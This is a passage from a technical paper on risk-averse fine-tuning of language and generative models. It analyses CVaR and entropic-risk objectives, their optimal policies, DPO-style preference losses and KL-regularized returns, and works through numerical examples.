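| Method | Mean reward | Mean of the worst 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.271 | −1.147 |
| Training on expected reward | 0.852 | −0.370 |
| Flow Density Control | 0.633 | −0.604 |
| CVaR with a fixed threshold | 0.850 | −0.306 |

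The CVaR method improved the worst images with almost no loss in the mean. Its gain of 0.064 over ordinary training is about twice the reported uncertainty of roughly 0.03 on each figure. Diversity fell slightly. The experiment matched the runs by computing time, not by KL divergence from the pretrained model. Since the CVaR score is five times as steep as the reward below the threshold, some of the gain may come from a stronger push away from that model.

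The third method in the table, Flow Density Control (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025), handles general objectives by repeatedly fine-tuning on a linear approximation of the objective at the current model. In a two-dimensional test with narrow strips of very high cost, training on the average cost raised the mean cost of the worst 1 per cent from 262.5 to 288.2. Two rounds of Flow Density Control on CVaR lowered it to 90.0.

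De Santi and colleagues prove fast convergence to the global optimum for concave objectives and convergence to a stationary point for others. They mistakenly class lower-tail CVaR as concave in the distribution and upper-tail CVaR as not concave. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, point out that the CVaR of a cost is concave in the probabilities, and the upper tail of a reward has the same form. The lower tail is convex, like every optimized certainty equivalent, so only the weaker guarantee applies to risk-averse training. In the running example at α = 0.05, the linear approximation at the reference policy gives every response the same value, so the method would never leave that policy.

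Upper-tail CVaR has a single optimum, but it can be unhelpful. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp((r − η)₊/(γβ)), where γ is the share of best responses that counts, and the flat region now lies below the threshold η. At γ = 0.1 the reference policy is already optimal in the example, because B, the best response, makes up more than a tenth of its answers. C therefore keeps its probability of 10 per cent. With continuous rewards, the reference policy can usually still be improved. Wang, De Santi and colleagues trained a molecule generator on the best 10 per cent of its output. The mean of that tail was 183.4, compared with 167.1 under ordinary training, though the ranges overlap given the reported uncertainties of 15.8 and 7.2. The mean over all molecules was lower, at 27.1 compared with 29.8.

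Some uses of CVaR do not lead to such a formula. *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) uses a CVaR penalty to make a generator reproduce the extremes of a dataset, such as river flows in the Ohio basin. The goal is to match a distribution rather than maximize a reward.

### Ties at the quantile

With discrete rewards, the worst α fraction usually contains only part of the probability at the quantile. A definition of CVaR that ignores this can fail to be coherent, as Acerbi and Tasche warn in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2001). Expected Shortfall is another name for CVaR.

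At the optimum for α = 0.1, the worst tenth consists almost entirely of A but contains only 18 per cent of A's probability. The worst-case ratio q*/π* is therefore 1.8 at A, compared with 10 at C and 0 at B. The implied reward bends at A, where its slope changes from 10 to 0.

The bend also keeps the slope of V from approaching zero near the best threshold, η = 1. The slope is 1 just below this threshold and −4.6 just above, so gradient ascent with a fixed step keeps crossing the peak. Setting the threshold slightly too low is safer than setting it slightly too high. A threshold of 0.9 gives almost exactly the optimal policy, while 1.1 starts to penalize A, lowers its probability to 0.431 and reduces the policy's score from 0.789 to 0.727.

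Pass/fail rewards are the extreme case, since every response is tied with many others. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, CVaR is zero until the failure rate drops below α. If the reference policy's failure rate on a prompt is above α, V has two candidate peaks. At η = 0 the policy stays at π_ref and scores 0. At η = 1 the policy multiplies the reference odds of success by exp(1/(αβ)) and scores close to 1 + β log p, where p is the reference policy's success rate. The score is higher at η = 1 when p exceeds about exp(−1/β). At α = 0.1 and β = 1, the optimal policy stays at π_ref on prompts with a reference success rate below about 37 per cent and solves the others almost every time. An entropic objective raises the success rate on both kinds of prompt.

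### Sampling and reward errors

Only the responses in the tail, about αN of N samples, contribute to a CVaR gradient. Chaudhary and colleagues weight each of these by its shortfall from the batch's α-quantile. For a tail of a given shape, the variance of the gradient estimate grows roughly as 1/α, so halving α doubles the number of samples needed for the same precision.

When αN is at most 1, where N is the number of answers sampled per prompt, the estimated CVaR gradient is exactly zero whatever the rewards are. For example, with eight answers and α = 0.1, the empirical quantile is the lowest reward in the group, so no reward falls below it. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid this by pooling responses to many prompts, but the worst returns in the batch may then come mainly from the hardest prompts. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) instead adds gradients of the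 quantile itself to CVaR training.

Estimating the threshold from the reference policy is easier. The weights exp(−(η − r)₊/(αβ)) never exceed 1, so a few rare responses cannot dominate their average the way they can dominate the standard partition function. In the running example, the two peaks differ by 0.605. An estimate of this difference from 100 scored reference responses has a standard error of 0.23, which is usually small enough to choose the right peak.

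The same bound makes it possible to sample from the optimal policy without training. The procedure draws a response from π_ref, accepts it with probability exp(−(η* − r)₊/(αβ)), and otherwise draws again. At α = 0.1 and β = 2, it always accepts A and B, accepts C about twice in a billion draws, and needs 1.11 draws per answer on average. It requires a reward score for each draw at deployment, and it needs many draws per answer when the best threshold excludes most of what the reference policy produces.

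The flat region protects against some errors in the reward model. The discussion of entropic risk used a worthless fourth response with a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken reward of 27. The standard Gibbs policy gives this response 27 per cent of the time. The CVaR policy treats it like any other response above the threshold and gives it about once in 900,000 answers. As with entropic risk, the protection has a limit. Once the mistaken reward exceeds 28.4, the globally optimal policy gives that response every time.

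At the low end, Shapiro and Li prove that CVaR and similar measures are not statistically robust, because an arbitrarily small probability of a sufficiently extreme outcome can change their value by any amount. The optimal policy can be much more stable than the value. Recording C's reward as −300 instead of −3 lowers the reference policy's CVaR from −3 to −300, but the best threshold is still 1, and the optimal policy's probability of C, already 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, only gets smaller. It does more damage to record a good response's reward as just below the threshold, where every error is multiplied by 1/α.

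### Adding the mean back

A mixture of the mean and CVaR removes the flat region. Let

ρ = w E[r] + (1 − w) CVaR(r), with w between 0 and 1.

This is still an optimized certainty equivalent with one threshold, and its optimal policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp([w r(y) − (1 − w)(η* − r(y))₊/α]/β),

where η* is again an α-quantile of the reward under π*. The implied reward has slope w above the threshold and w + (1 − w)/α below it. The policy therefore distinguishes good responses from acceptable ones as standard training would with β/w in place of β. At α = 0.1 and β = 2, the running example gives these results.

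| Weight on the mean, w | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) | Implied gap, B over A | Implied gap, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 | 32.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 22 |
| 1 | 0.426 | 0.562 | 0.012 | 1 | 4 |

For any w above zero, the implied reward strictly increases with the true reward, so in principle we can recover the true reward from the policy if we know the threshold.

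The weight w also shrinks the differences between good responses. To avoid this, we can add CVaR to the expected reward instead of averaging the two, and maximize E[r] + c CVaR(r) − β KL(π‖π_ref). The slope above the threshold is then 1, so those differences keep their full size. With c = 1 and β = 2, the optimal policy is (0.431, 0.569, 2 × 10⁻¹¹), which is essentially the standard Gibbs policy with C removed and the other two probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

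A second local optimum remains, however. At c = 1, the policy that nearly always answers B scores 2.178, not far below the optimum of 2.296, and it becomes the better of the two when c exceeds about 1.12. At that point, a small change in the weight on CVaR raises B's probability from 57 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

This jump affects methods that treat CVaR as a constraint. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, maximize a portfolio's expected return subject to limits on CVaR, and c is the multiplier for such a limit. A portfolio's weights change its returns but not the probabilities of market outcomes, so the problem stays convex and a suitable multiplier exists under standard conditions. A policy does change the probabilities, so a suitable multiplier may not exist. In the example, the optimal policy's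 CVaR jumps from 1 to about 1.97 as c rises. A developer who requires a CVaR of at least 1.5 could meet that limit exactly with a policy that answers A 5 per cent of the time and B otherwise, but no fixed c makes that policy optimal.

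## From the optimal policy back to a preference loss

DPO works because a policy's log-ratios determine the reward it optimizes up to a constant, which cancels in Bradley–Terry comparisons. When the risk measure applies to the policy's responses, the log-ratios determine a transformed reward. Preference probabilities still depend on differences in r itself, so a preference loss has to undo the transform. We can do this for entropic risk, with a drawback, but not for CVaR.

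### When the constant cancels

Write l(y) = log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) for the log-ratio of a response, and T for the transform that takes r to the implied reward. The optimality condition is

βl(y) = T(r(y)) + c,

where c is the same for every response to a prompt. Solving for the reward gap between two responses gives

r(y1) − r(y2) = T⁻¹(βl(y1) − c) − T⁻¹(βl(y2) − c).

Changing c shifts both arguments equally. The difference stays the same for every pair only if T⁻¹ has the same slope everywhere, so c cancels only if T is linear. For a shift-invariant functional the slope of T averages one under π*, so a linear T has slope one and the formula is DPO's. (In f-DPO the constant cancels because it is added to the reward after the non-linear function has acted on the density ratio.)

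With a non-linear T, the loss needs the value of c for each prompt. DPO's own constant, β log Z, would be a discouraging precedent. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that with normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. But the condition on the average slope offers another route. For an optimized certainty equivalent, T(r) = u(r − η*), and c is the number that solves

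E_π*[u′(u⁻¹(βl − c))] = 1.

This usually needs a numerical solution. The exponential utility is the exception because its slope is linear in its value, u′ = 1 − θu, so the condition involves only the average log-ratio.

Ra-DPO, the method in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, keeps the optimal policy in closed form by evaluating the risk under the reference policy. Each candidate token gets a risk-adjusted value that assumes π_ref generates the rest of the response. That value does not depend on the policy under training, so the objective is linear in the policy and the optimal policy is a Gibbs distribution at each token. The resulting loss is DPO's with an additional risk term for the log-ratios. The derivation of this loss replaces −Φ(X) with Φ(−X), where Φ is the risk functional. This is valid for an expectation, but for CVaR it exchanges the lower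 tail for the upper one.

### The entropic loss

Adding 1/θ to the entropic score does not change the policy, so we can write the optimality condition as

βl(y) = (1 − exp(−θ(r(y) − η*)))/θ + c.

Average both sides over the policy's responses. The left side becomes βK, where K = KL(π*‖π_ref) is the divergence for this prompt. By the definition of η*, the exponential averages one, so the first term on the right averages zero. Hence c = βK, and rearranging gives

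exp(−θ(r(y) − η*)) = 1 + θβ(K − l(y)).

Taking logarithms and subtracting removes η*. With l1 and l2 for the two log-ratios,

r(y1) − r(y2) = −(1/θ) log[(1 + θβ(K − l1))/(1 + θβ(K − l2))].

For small θ, log(1 + θβ(K − l)) is close to θβ(K − l), so the right side tends to β(l1 − l2), the DPO margin.

In the running example at θ = 1 and β = 2, K is 0.1355 and η* is 1.444. The formula recovers all three rewards.

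| Response | π* | l | 1 + θβ(K − l) | η* − (1/θ) log of the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.433 | −0.144 | 1.559 | 1 |
| B | 0.567 | 0.349 | 0.573 | 2 |
| C | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ | −41.9 | 85.1 | −3 |

The gap of B over A is log(1.559/0.573) = 1, as it should be.

Putting the entropic margin into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the loss

L(π) = −E[log σ((1/θ) log[(1 + θβ(K − l_l))/(1 + θβ(K − l_w))])],

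with l_w for the preferred response and l_l for the rejected one. At θ = 1 the logistic function and the logarithm cancel, and the predicted probability is a simple fraction. For B against A it is 1.559/(1.559 + 0.573) = 0.731.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) calls the reward that makes a given policy optimal the "induced reward". This reward depends on the objective we assume. For example, the standard Gibbs policy (0.426, 0.562, 0.012) is the risk-neutral optimum when A beats C by 4. Under the entropic objective with θ = 1, the same policy is optimal when B beats A by 1.08 and A beats C by only 1.29. A risk-averse developer who believed the gap between A and C to be 4 would not accept a policy that produces C more than 1 per cent of the time.

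### Limits of the entropic loss

The logarithm requires 1 + θβ(K − l) to be positive, so every log-ratio must satisfy

l(y) < K + 1/(θβ).

The limit exists because the score levels off as the reward grows, so even an infinite reward can raise a response's probability by only a bounded factor. In the example, the limit on log(π/π_ref) is 0.636, so no response can become more than 1.89 times as likely as under π_ref. With the same θ and β = 0.1, a typical value for DPO, the limit on the log-ratio is K + 10.

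Training begins at the reference policy, where every l and K is zero, well inside the limit, but the loss does not keep the policy inside it. As a preferred response approaches the limit, its margin grows without bound and its loss goes to zero, so one gradient step can move the policy to where the loss is undefined. An implementation would have to clip the log-ratio or shorten the step. For risk-seeking θ, the limit is a lower bound, l > K − 1/(|θ|β), and rejected responses are the ones that approach it.

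The product θβ controls how far the loss departs from DPO. It is dimensionless because θ is measured per unit of reward and β in units of reward. If θβ(K − l) is small for every response in the data, DPO's margin is a good approximation. At θβ = 0.1, a response whose log-ratio is 1 below K gives a factor of 1.1, and one whose log-ratio is 10 below K gives a factor of 2.

The factor also changes the gradient. DPO gives the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses the same weight, β, but here each has the weight β/(1 + θβ(K − l)), which at the optimum is 3.49 for B, 1.28 for A and 0.02 for C. The gradient that lowers the probability of C is therefore very weak once C is rare. If training stops when C has a probability of one in a million, the margin between A and C is 2.75 instead of 4, and the average loss on comparisons between them is 0.112, against a minimum of 0.090. Closing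 this small difference would require the probability of C to fall by another thirteen orders of magnitude.

The loss needs an estimate of K for every prompt, and errors in K distort the margins. In the example, setting K to zero raises the apparent gap of B over A from 1 to 1.45, and setting it to 0.2 lowers the gap to 0.88. K is an average of log-ratios, so it is much easier to estimate than Z. In the normal example above, with β = 0.1, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 10 under the standard Gibbs policy, so 100 responses are enough to estimate K = 50 to within about 1. But the responses must come from the policy under training, so the entropic loss requires generating text during training, whereas DPO can use a fixed set of comparisons.

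A network that predicts the limit directly, without estimating K, would not solve the problem. With l_max = K + 1/(θβ), the margin becomes

(1/θ) log[(l_max − l2)/(l_max − l1)],

and β appears only inside l_max. For any positive l_max there is a policy that fits all the comparisons perfectly, and each such policy is a solution for a different KL coefficient. If l_max were free, training could settle at any strength of regularization, possibly a different one for each prompt.

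Even with the right K, the loss cannot tell a maximum of the risk-averse objective from its other stationary points. All of them satisfy the optimality condition, so all of them reproduce the true preference probabilities. We can check which kind we have from the log-ratios alone. The worst-case density ratio is 1 + θβ(K − l), and its variance is θ²β² times the variance of l. Applying the concavity condition for entropic risk at a stationary point, we find that it is a strict local maximum if

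θβ Var_π(l) < 1,

and is not a maximum if the left side exceeds 1. At the θ = 1 solution the left side is 0.12. At the worse of the two optima for θ = 15, which produces C 6 per cent of the time, it is 0.52, so the test correctly reports a local maximum but cannot reveal that a better one exists. At that policy the log-ratios of A and B also differ by only about 5 × 10⁻²⁷. The formula could recover their reward gap in exact arithmetic, but no computer could do so with ordinary floating-point numbers.

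This failure is easier to see when comparisons are unanimous. Suppose a prompt has two responses, each with reference probability 0.5, and annotators always prefer the first, so the reward gap under Bradley–Terry is infinite. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO then drives the second response's probability to zero whatever the value of β. They add that a few labels can easily be unanimous when the true preference rate is 80 per cent. The entropic loss also drives that probability to zero when θβ is below 3.59. Above that value, the preferred response reaches its limit before the rejected response's probability reaches zero. At θβ = 4, the loss is zero when the policy still gives the rejected response 31 per cent of the time. This policy is a poor local optimum of the kind found at θ = 15,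 and a run that starts at the reference policy reaches it before any better one.

### Why CVaR has no inverse

The entropic score flattens as rewards rise, so a given difference in reward produces a smaller difference in log-ratios when both responses are good. The CVaR score is constant for rewards at or above the threshold η*, so no function of the log-ratios can distinguish between rewards in that range.

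In the example at α = 0.1 and β = 2, the optimal policy raises the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, 1.11. A preference loss that computes rewards from log-ratios would therefore assign probability 1/2 to B beating A, although B wins 73.1 per cent of the time. The average loss on those comparisons would be 0.693, compared with 0.582 for a correct model. The CVaR optimum thus does not minimize the loss, and training would move the policy away from it.

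When two responses fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the log-ratios give only the distance from the lower reward up to η*, which is a lower bound on the reward gap. B's reward exceeds C's by 5, but the policy implies a gap of 4, the same as for A over C. The policy gives the exact gap, αβ(l1 − l2), only when both responses are at or below the threshold.

Applying this last formula to every pair gives ordinary DPO with αβ in place of β. In the example, the KL coefficient would fall from 2 to 0.2, and the trained policy would be the worse of the CVaR objective's two local optima, which answers B 99.2 per cent of the time.

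Mixing CVaR with the mean restores the inverse. With weight w on the mean, the implied reward rises everywhere, so the α-quantile of the reward under the policy corresponds to the α-quantile of the log-ratio. Calling the latter l_α, we get

r(y) − η* = β(l(y) − l_α)/k,

where k = w if l(y) ≥ l_α, and k = w + (1 − w)/α otherwise. At w = 0.5 and α = 0.1 the two values of k are 0.5 and 5.5. The implied gaps at that optimum were 0.5 for B over A and 22 for A over C, and dividing by the matching k returns 1 and 4. The loss now needs a quantile of the log-ratio for each prompt instead of K, and estimating a low quantile takes at least 1/α responses from the current policy. A small w brings the original difficulty back gradually, because it multiplies errors in the log-ratios of good responses by 1/w.

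### What comparisons determine

Comparisons leave one constant per prompt undetermined, but they fix the reward's scale, because a win rate of 73.1 per cent always means a reward gap of 1. Rewards are therefore in logits (log-odds of winning), and the values of θ and β depend on that unit. A risk aversion of θ = 1, for example, means 1 per logit. If a developer divides the reward model's output by its standard deviation, they must multiply θ by that standard deviation and divide β by it to keep the same policy, which leaves the product θβ unchanged.

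Shift-invariant functionals give the same policy whatever the missing constant is, but an objective that applies a fixed utility to the reward generally does not. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any non-linear transform of a Bradley–Terry reward is sensitive to this constant, which the data cannot identify. They fix the constant by subtracting the reward of a chosen reference response from each reward.

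The exponential utility without the logarithm shows how much this matters. Take the objective

E_π[−exp(−θr)/θ] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Adding k to every reward multiplies the utility by exp(−θk), which has the same effect on the policy as replacing β with β exp(θk). At θ = 1 and β = 2, the optimal policy produces C with probability of about five in a million. Adding 5 to all three rewards raises the effective KL coefficient to 297 and C's probability to 9.4 per cent, close to its reference value, without changing any preference probability. The appendix to *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* describes optimizing entropic risk and exponential utility as equivalent. They are equivalent without a KL penalty, because the logarithm preserves rankings, but not with one.

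Shift invariance protects only against a constant shared by all the rewards in the functional, so the problem returns if the functional pools several prompts, each with its own constant. Suppose two equally common prompts are both copies of the running example, but the reward model scores every response to the second 5 higher. C then has a reward of 2 on the second prompt. Under the reference policy, the worst 5 per cent of the pooled responses are all C from the first prompt, so the pooled CVaR at α = 0.05 leaves out the second prompt's harmful answers. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier RLHF work shifted rewards to average zero on each prompt. This makes pooling well defined, but the zero point is a convention, since comparisons within a prompt cannot show whether one prompt's answers are worse than another's.

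Risk aversion can also apply to the training loss on comparisons. This is a different problem from risk over the policy's responses. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* uses a squared-error loss and finds that a risk functional over prompts or sampled pairs leaves the solution for each prompt unchanged. The reason is that the error is zero for every pair at the solution, so there is nothing to reweight. DPO's logistic loss is never zero on noisy comparisons, and there risk aversion does move the solution. Suppose we minimize the entropic risk (1/t) log E[exp(t × loss)] over labelled comparisons. If the true probability of a win is p and the model predicts q, the minimum satisfies

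q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(1+t)).

All the fitted gaps are multiplied by 1/(1 + t), and the policy is the standard Gibbs policy with β(1 + t) in place of β. In the example, the KL coefficient becomes 4 at t = 1. Risk aversion about comparisons therefore keeps the policy closer to π_ref without specifically discouraging C.

### Fitting the reward first

The alternative is to fit r to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and then solve the risk-sensitive problem for that r, which is the two-step procedure DPO was designed to avoid. This approach doesn't require an inverse, so flat regions and kinks cause no difficulty in the likelihood. Liu and colleagues follow this order for CVaR, training a reward model on preferences before optimizing the policy.

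The constants also cause less trouble in this direction. Subtracting the optimality condition for one response from that for another gives

β(l1 − l2) = T(r1) − T(r2),

and c has cancelled even though T is non-linear, because T now acts on known rewards. Azar and colleagues use equations of this kind to fit a policy when the score is fixed in advance. For entropic risk, the only unknown on the right is η*, which the search over V finds from scored reference responses. We can then fit the log-ratio differences by least squares on any set of responses, without generating text from the policy during training. In the example the target for A over C is 83.5, which a practical version would cap.

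Matrenok and colleagues fit responses individually instead of in pairs, which requires the normalizing constant Z. They compute Z exactly by replacing each reward with its quantile among the reference policy's responses. If the rewards are continuous, these quantiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, so Z is β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. On LeetCode programming problems, their 8-billion-parameter model passed 32.7 per cent of test cases on average, compared with 30.2 per cent for DPO.

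The same device would make K the same on every prompt for the entropic objective. At θ = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, K would be 0.21. But quantiles do not reflect the size of the harm. If a model's worst 1 per cent of answers go from mediocre to catastrophic, their quantiles stay the same, so a risk-averse objective on quantiles would not change.

Going that far is often unnecessary, because risk aversion makes the constant easier to estimate. For positive θ, Z is the average of exp(−exp(−θ(r − η*))/(βθ)) over reference responses. No term exceeds 1, and a response with reward η* contributes exp(−1/(θβ)). At θβ = 2, the largest possible term is 1.6 times the contribution of a response with reward η*, so a modest sample is enough unless good responses are rare. At θβ = 0.1, the largest term can be 22,000 times that contribution, and rare high rewards again dominate the average.

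With reinforcement learning, we can instead recompute the transform during training. For entropic risk, Nass and colleagues note that standard algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then apply directly. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*. At each step, they estimate the objective's functional derivative from a group of sampled answers and use it as the reward in GRPO.

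Takakura and colleagues mainly apply their method to models whose users will draw several answers and keep the best one. In one test, half of the objective favoured answers of about 50 tokens and the other half favoured answers of about 150. Ordinary GRPO trained the model to write medium-length answers that suited neither goal, while the non-linear version trained it to write both short and long ones. The expected reward of the best of N answers is concave in the policy, and Takakura and colleagues prove that their method converges to the global optimum at an exponential rate for smooth concave objectives. The algorithm also runs on risk-averse objectives, but the proof does not cover them.

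Like standard GRPO, their practical algorithm divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. A pass/fail reward takes only two values, so after this step every increasing transform gives the same numbers, and the risk functional has no effect on the reward term. A risk-sensitive version for pass/fail rewards has to leave the division out.

Using a separate reward model also provides some protection against overfitting. When all the labels for a pair agree, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, but Azar and colleagues note that in practice reward models underfit such pairs, giving a finite gap. The policy then stays closer to π_ref than it would under DPO. This matters more under risk aversion because the transform magnifies gaps between low rewards, so limiting the fitted rewards also limits how strongly training changes the policy. However, the reward model must score responses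 unlike those in the comparison data, and its errors on those responses affect the policy through the same transform.

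## Risk taken over the regularized return

The implied reward depends on the risk functional ρ when the KL penalty is outside it, but not when the penalty is inside. If we maximize ρ(G), where G(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the standard Gibbs policy is optimal for every risk-averse ρ, and DPO's formula for the implied reward is unchanged.

### Why the Gibbs policy stays optimal

Write π_Gibbs for the standard Gibbs policy. Its formula gives r(y) = β log(π_Gibbs(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the regularized return gives

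G(y) = β log Z − β log(π(y)/π_Gibbs(y)).

When π is the Gibbs policy, the last term vanishes and every response has the same return, β log Z. The policy's responses still differ in reward, but there is no variation in return for a risk functional to penalize.

Suppose that ρ never exceeds the mean and leaves constants unchanged. Then for any policy

ρ(G) ≤ E_π[G] = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_Gibbs) ≤ β log Z,

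and the Gibbs policy attains the upper limit. The second inequality is strict for every other policy, so the optimum is unique. The proof does not need shift invariance, monotonicity or concavity. It covers CVaR, mean–variance, spectral measures with decreasing weights and entropic risk with positive θ. It also covers every optimized certainty equivalent, because a concave utility with u(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero never rises above the line u(t) = t.

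The running example shows the effect at β = 2.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Mean of G | Entropic, θ = 1 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.000 | −0.809 | −1.000 |
| 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 | 1.213 | 0.669 | 0.347 |
| Gibbs policy without C: 0.431, 0.569, 0 | 1.296 | 1.296 | 1.296 |
| Gibbs policy: 0.426, 0.562, 0.012 | 1.319 | 1.319 | 1.319 |

Deleting C from the Gibbs policy raised the entropic score from 0.570 to 1.173 with the penalty outside, but lowers it slightly with the penalty inside. C has a reward of −3, but the Gibbs policy makes it so much rarer than π_ref does that its penalty term adds 4.319, raising its return to 1.319. A developer who puts the penalty inside and optimizes fully therefore gets the ordinary RLHF policy, including its 1.2 per cent chance of the harmful response.

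The formula for G gives a response a low return when the policy produces it too often relative to the Gibbs policy, whatever its reward. The worst tail of G is therefore also not the set of the most harmful responses.

Functionals that exceed the mean need separate treatment because the Gibbs policy may not be optimal for them. For instance, the average of the best half of returns (an upper-tail CVaR) is 1.8 under the reference policy but 1.319 under the Gibbs policy.

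### Entropic risk and the Rényi divergence

For entropic risk we can compute the exact loss from using any other policy. The Rényi divergence of order a is

D_a(p‖q) = (1/(a − 1)) log Σ p(y)^a q(y)^(1−a),

which tends to the KL divergence as a approaches 1. Substituting the formula for G into the entropic value gives

−(1/θ) log E_π[exp(−θG)] = β log Z − (1/θ) log Σ π(y)^(1+θβ) π_Gibbs(y)^(−θβ)
= β log Z − β D_(1+θβ)(π‖π_Gibbs).

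At θ = 1 and β = 2, the order is 3, and the reference policy's divergence from the Gibbs policy is 1.064. The table's value of −0.809 is 1.319 − 2 × 1.064.

A Rényi divergence of positive order is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Gibbs policy is therefore the unique optimum whenever θ > −1/β. This range includes moderately risk-seeking objectives that the general proof does not cover.

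The result fails at θ = −1/β, where the order is zero. Every policy that gives all responses positive probability then scores β log Z, so these policies all tie. Below that value, the Gibbs policy is the worst of them, and the objective has no maximum. At θ = −1 in the example, a policy that gives C a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and divides the rest between A and B scores about 15.4. C's rarity gives it a very large return, which a sufficiently risk-seeking functional weights heavily.

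Putting the penalty inside also removes the poor local optima that the risk-averse objectives had before. For entropic risk this follows from the sum in the Rényi divergence, which is strictly convex in π for orders above 1 and strictly concave for orders between 0 and 1. For an optimized certainty equivalent with non-decreasing utility, mix a small amount of the Gibbs policy into π and let w = π/π_Gibbs. At fixed η, the expected utility changes at the rate

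Σ π_Gibbs(y) (1 − w(y)) h(w(y)), where h = u(G − η) − βu′(G − η).

As w rises, G falls, so u falls, u′ rises and h falls. The product (1 − w)(h(w) − h(1)) is therefore never negative and, since Σ π_Gibbs(1 − w) = 0, neither is the rate. When the penalty was outside the risk measure, training with CVaR at α = 0.05 stayed stuck at the reference policy, which scored −3. A mixture of 90 per cent reference policy and 10 per cent Gibbs policy already scores −2.815 when the penalty is inside.

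### Where the environment is random

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, prove the entropic result for control problems with many steps. Their cost per step can include −log π_ref, and their risk parameter η corresponds to θβ here. At each step, choosing actions with probabilities other than the optimal ones adds a Rényi divergence of order 1 + η to the cost. The risk parameter can still affect the optimal policy through the value of an action, which is its immediate cost plus

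(1/η) log E[exp(ηV(next state))],

where V is the lowest achievable risk-adjusted cost from the next state on. If the next state is certain, this expression equals V(next state) and η drops out. The policy that is optimal without risk sensitivity is then optimal for every η > −1. As Ito and Kashima point out, this is not obvious, because the regularized policy itself makes the system random.

Text generation meets the condition. In the formulation of Chaudhary and colleagues, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the next state follows with probability 1. The condition fails when the model calls a tool with unpredictable results or waits for a user's reply.

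Suppose that response B in the example triggers a tool call, and its reward is 5 or −1 with equal probability instead of a certain 2. At θ = 1, B is then worth the same as a certain reward of −0.309, and the optimal policy changes from (0.426, 0.562, 0.012) to (0.693, 0.288, 0.019). The policy still has the Gibbs form, with this risk-adjusted value in place of B's reward.

The control problem of Bhole and colleagues has the same division. Its risk parameter appears only in the penalty for changing the system's transitions, and when those transitions are deterministic, an adversary has nothing to reweight. For linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, Ito and Kashima find that η appears in the optimal policy only as a factor multiplying the noise covariance.

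The continuous-time version has another condition. In *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026) define the target by reweighting a system's uncontrolled paths by exp(−cost/λ), so λ plays the role of β. Minimizing the Rényi divergence of order 1 + θλ from this target is equivalent to risk-sensitive control with parameter θ, provided we divide the control-cost weight by the order. Without that change, the best control depends on θ. In units where the control weight is 1, the target uses exp(−cost) at θ = 0 but exp(−cost/2) at θ = 0.5.

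The adjustment is necessary because the log-ratio of a path's probability with control to its probability without control has a quadratic part and a random part with mean zero. The control cost of Kataoka and colleagues includes only the quadratic part. Omitting the random part leaves an expectation unchanged but changes the value of a risk functional.

The same distinction matters when implementing RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues note that in practice the penalty uses the log-ratio of the sampled token, not the full KL divergence over all possible tokens. The invariance requires the sampled log-ratio. For a one-token response, the full divergence is the same whichever token the policy draws, so a shift-invariant functional gives the same result as if the penalty were applied outside it.

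### When the model cannot represent the Gibbs policy

A real model may be unable to represent the Gibbs policy, and the best policy it can represent then depends on the risk functional. Suppose the model cannot distinguish A from C, so it must keep them in the 5 to 1 ratio they have under π_ref and can only choose the probability of B. Maximizing the entropic value of G under this restriction gives the following policies at β = 2.

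| θ | Rényi order | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.360 | 0.568 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.329 | 0.605 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.187 | 0.776 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.107 | 0.872 | 0.021 |

Risk aversion now reduces C, at the expense of A. Kataoka and colleagues call the two ends of this range zero-forcing and mass-covering. High orders heavily penalize a policy for producing what the target almost never produces, while orders below 1 put more weight on covering everything the target produces.

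Incomplete training can have a similar effect. Risk functionals that share an optimum still have different gradients elsewhere, so a run that stops early can end at a policy that depends on α or θ.

### Pooling different prompts

Under the Gibbs policy, the return equals β log Z for every response to a given prompt, but β log Z differs between prompts, so some risk remains if ρ applies to a whole batch. The Gibbs policy is still optimal for any optimized certainty equivalent with a non-decreasing utility, because replacing each return by its average for that prompt can't lower expected utility, by Jensen's inequality, and that average is at most β log Z.

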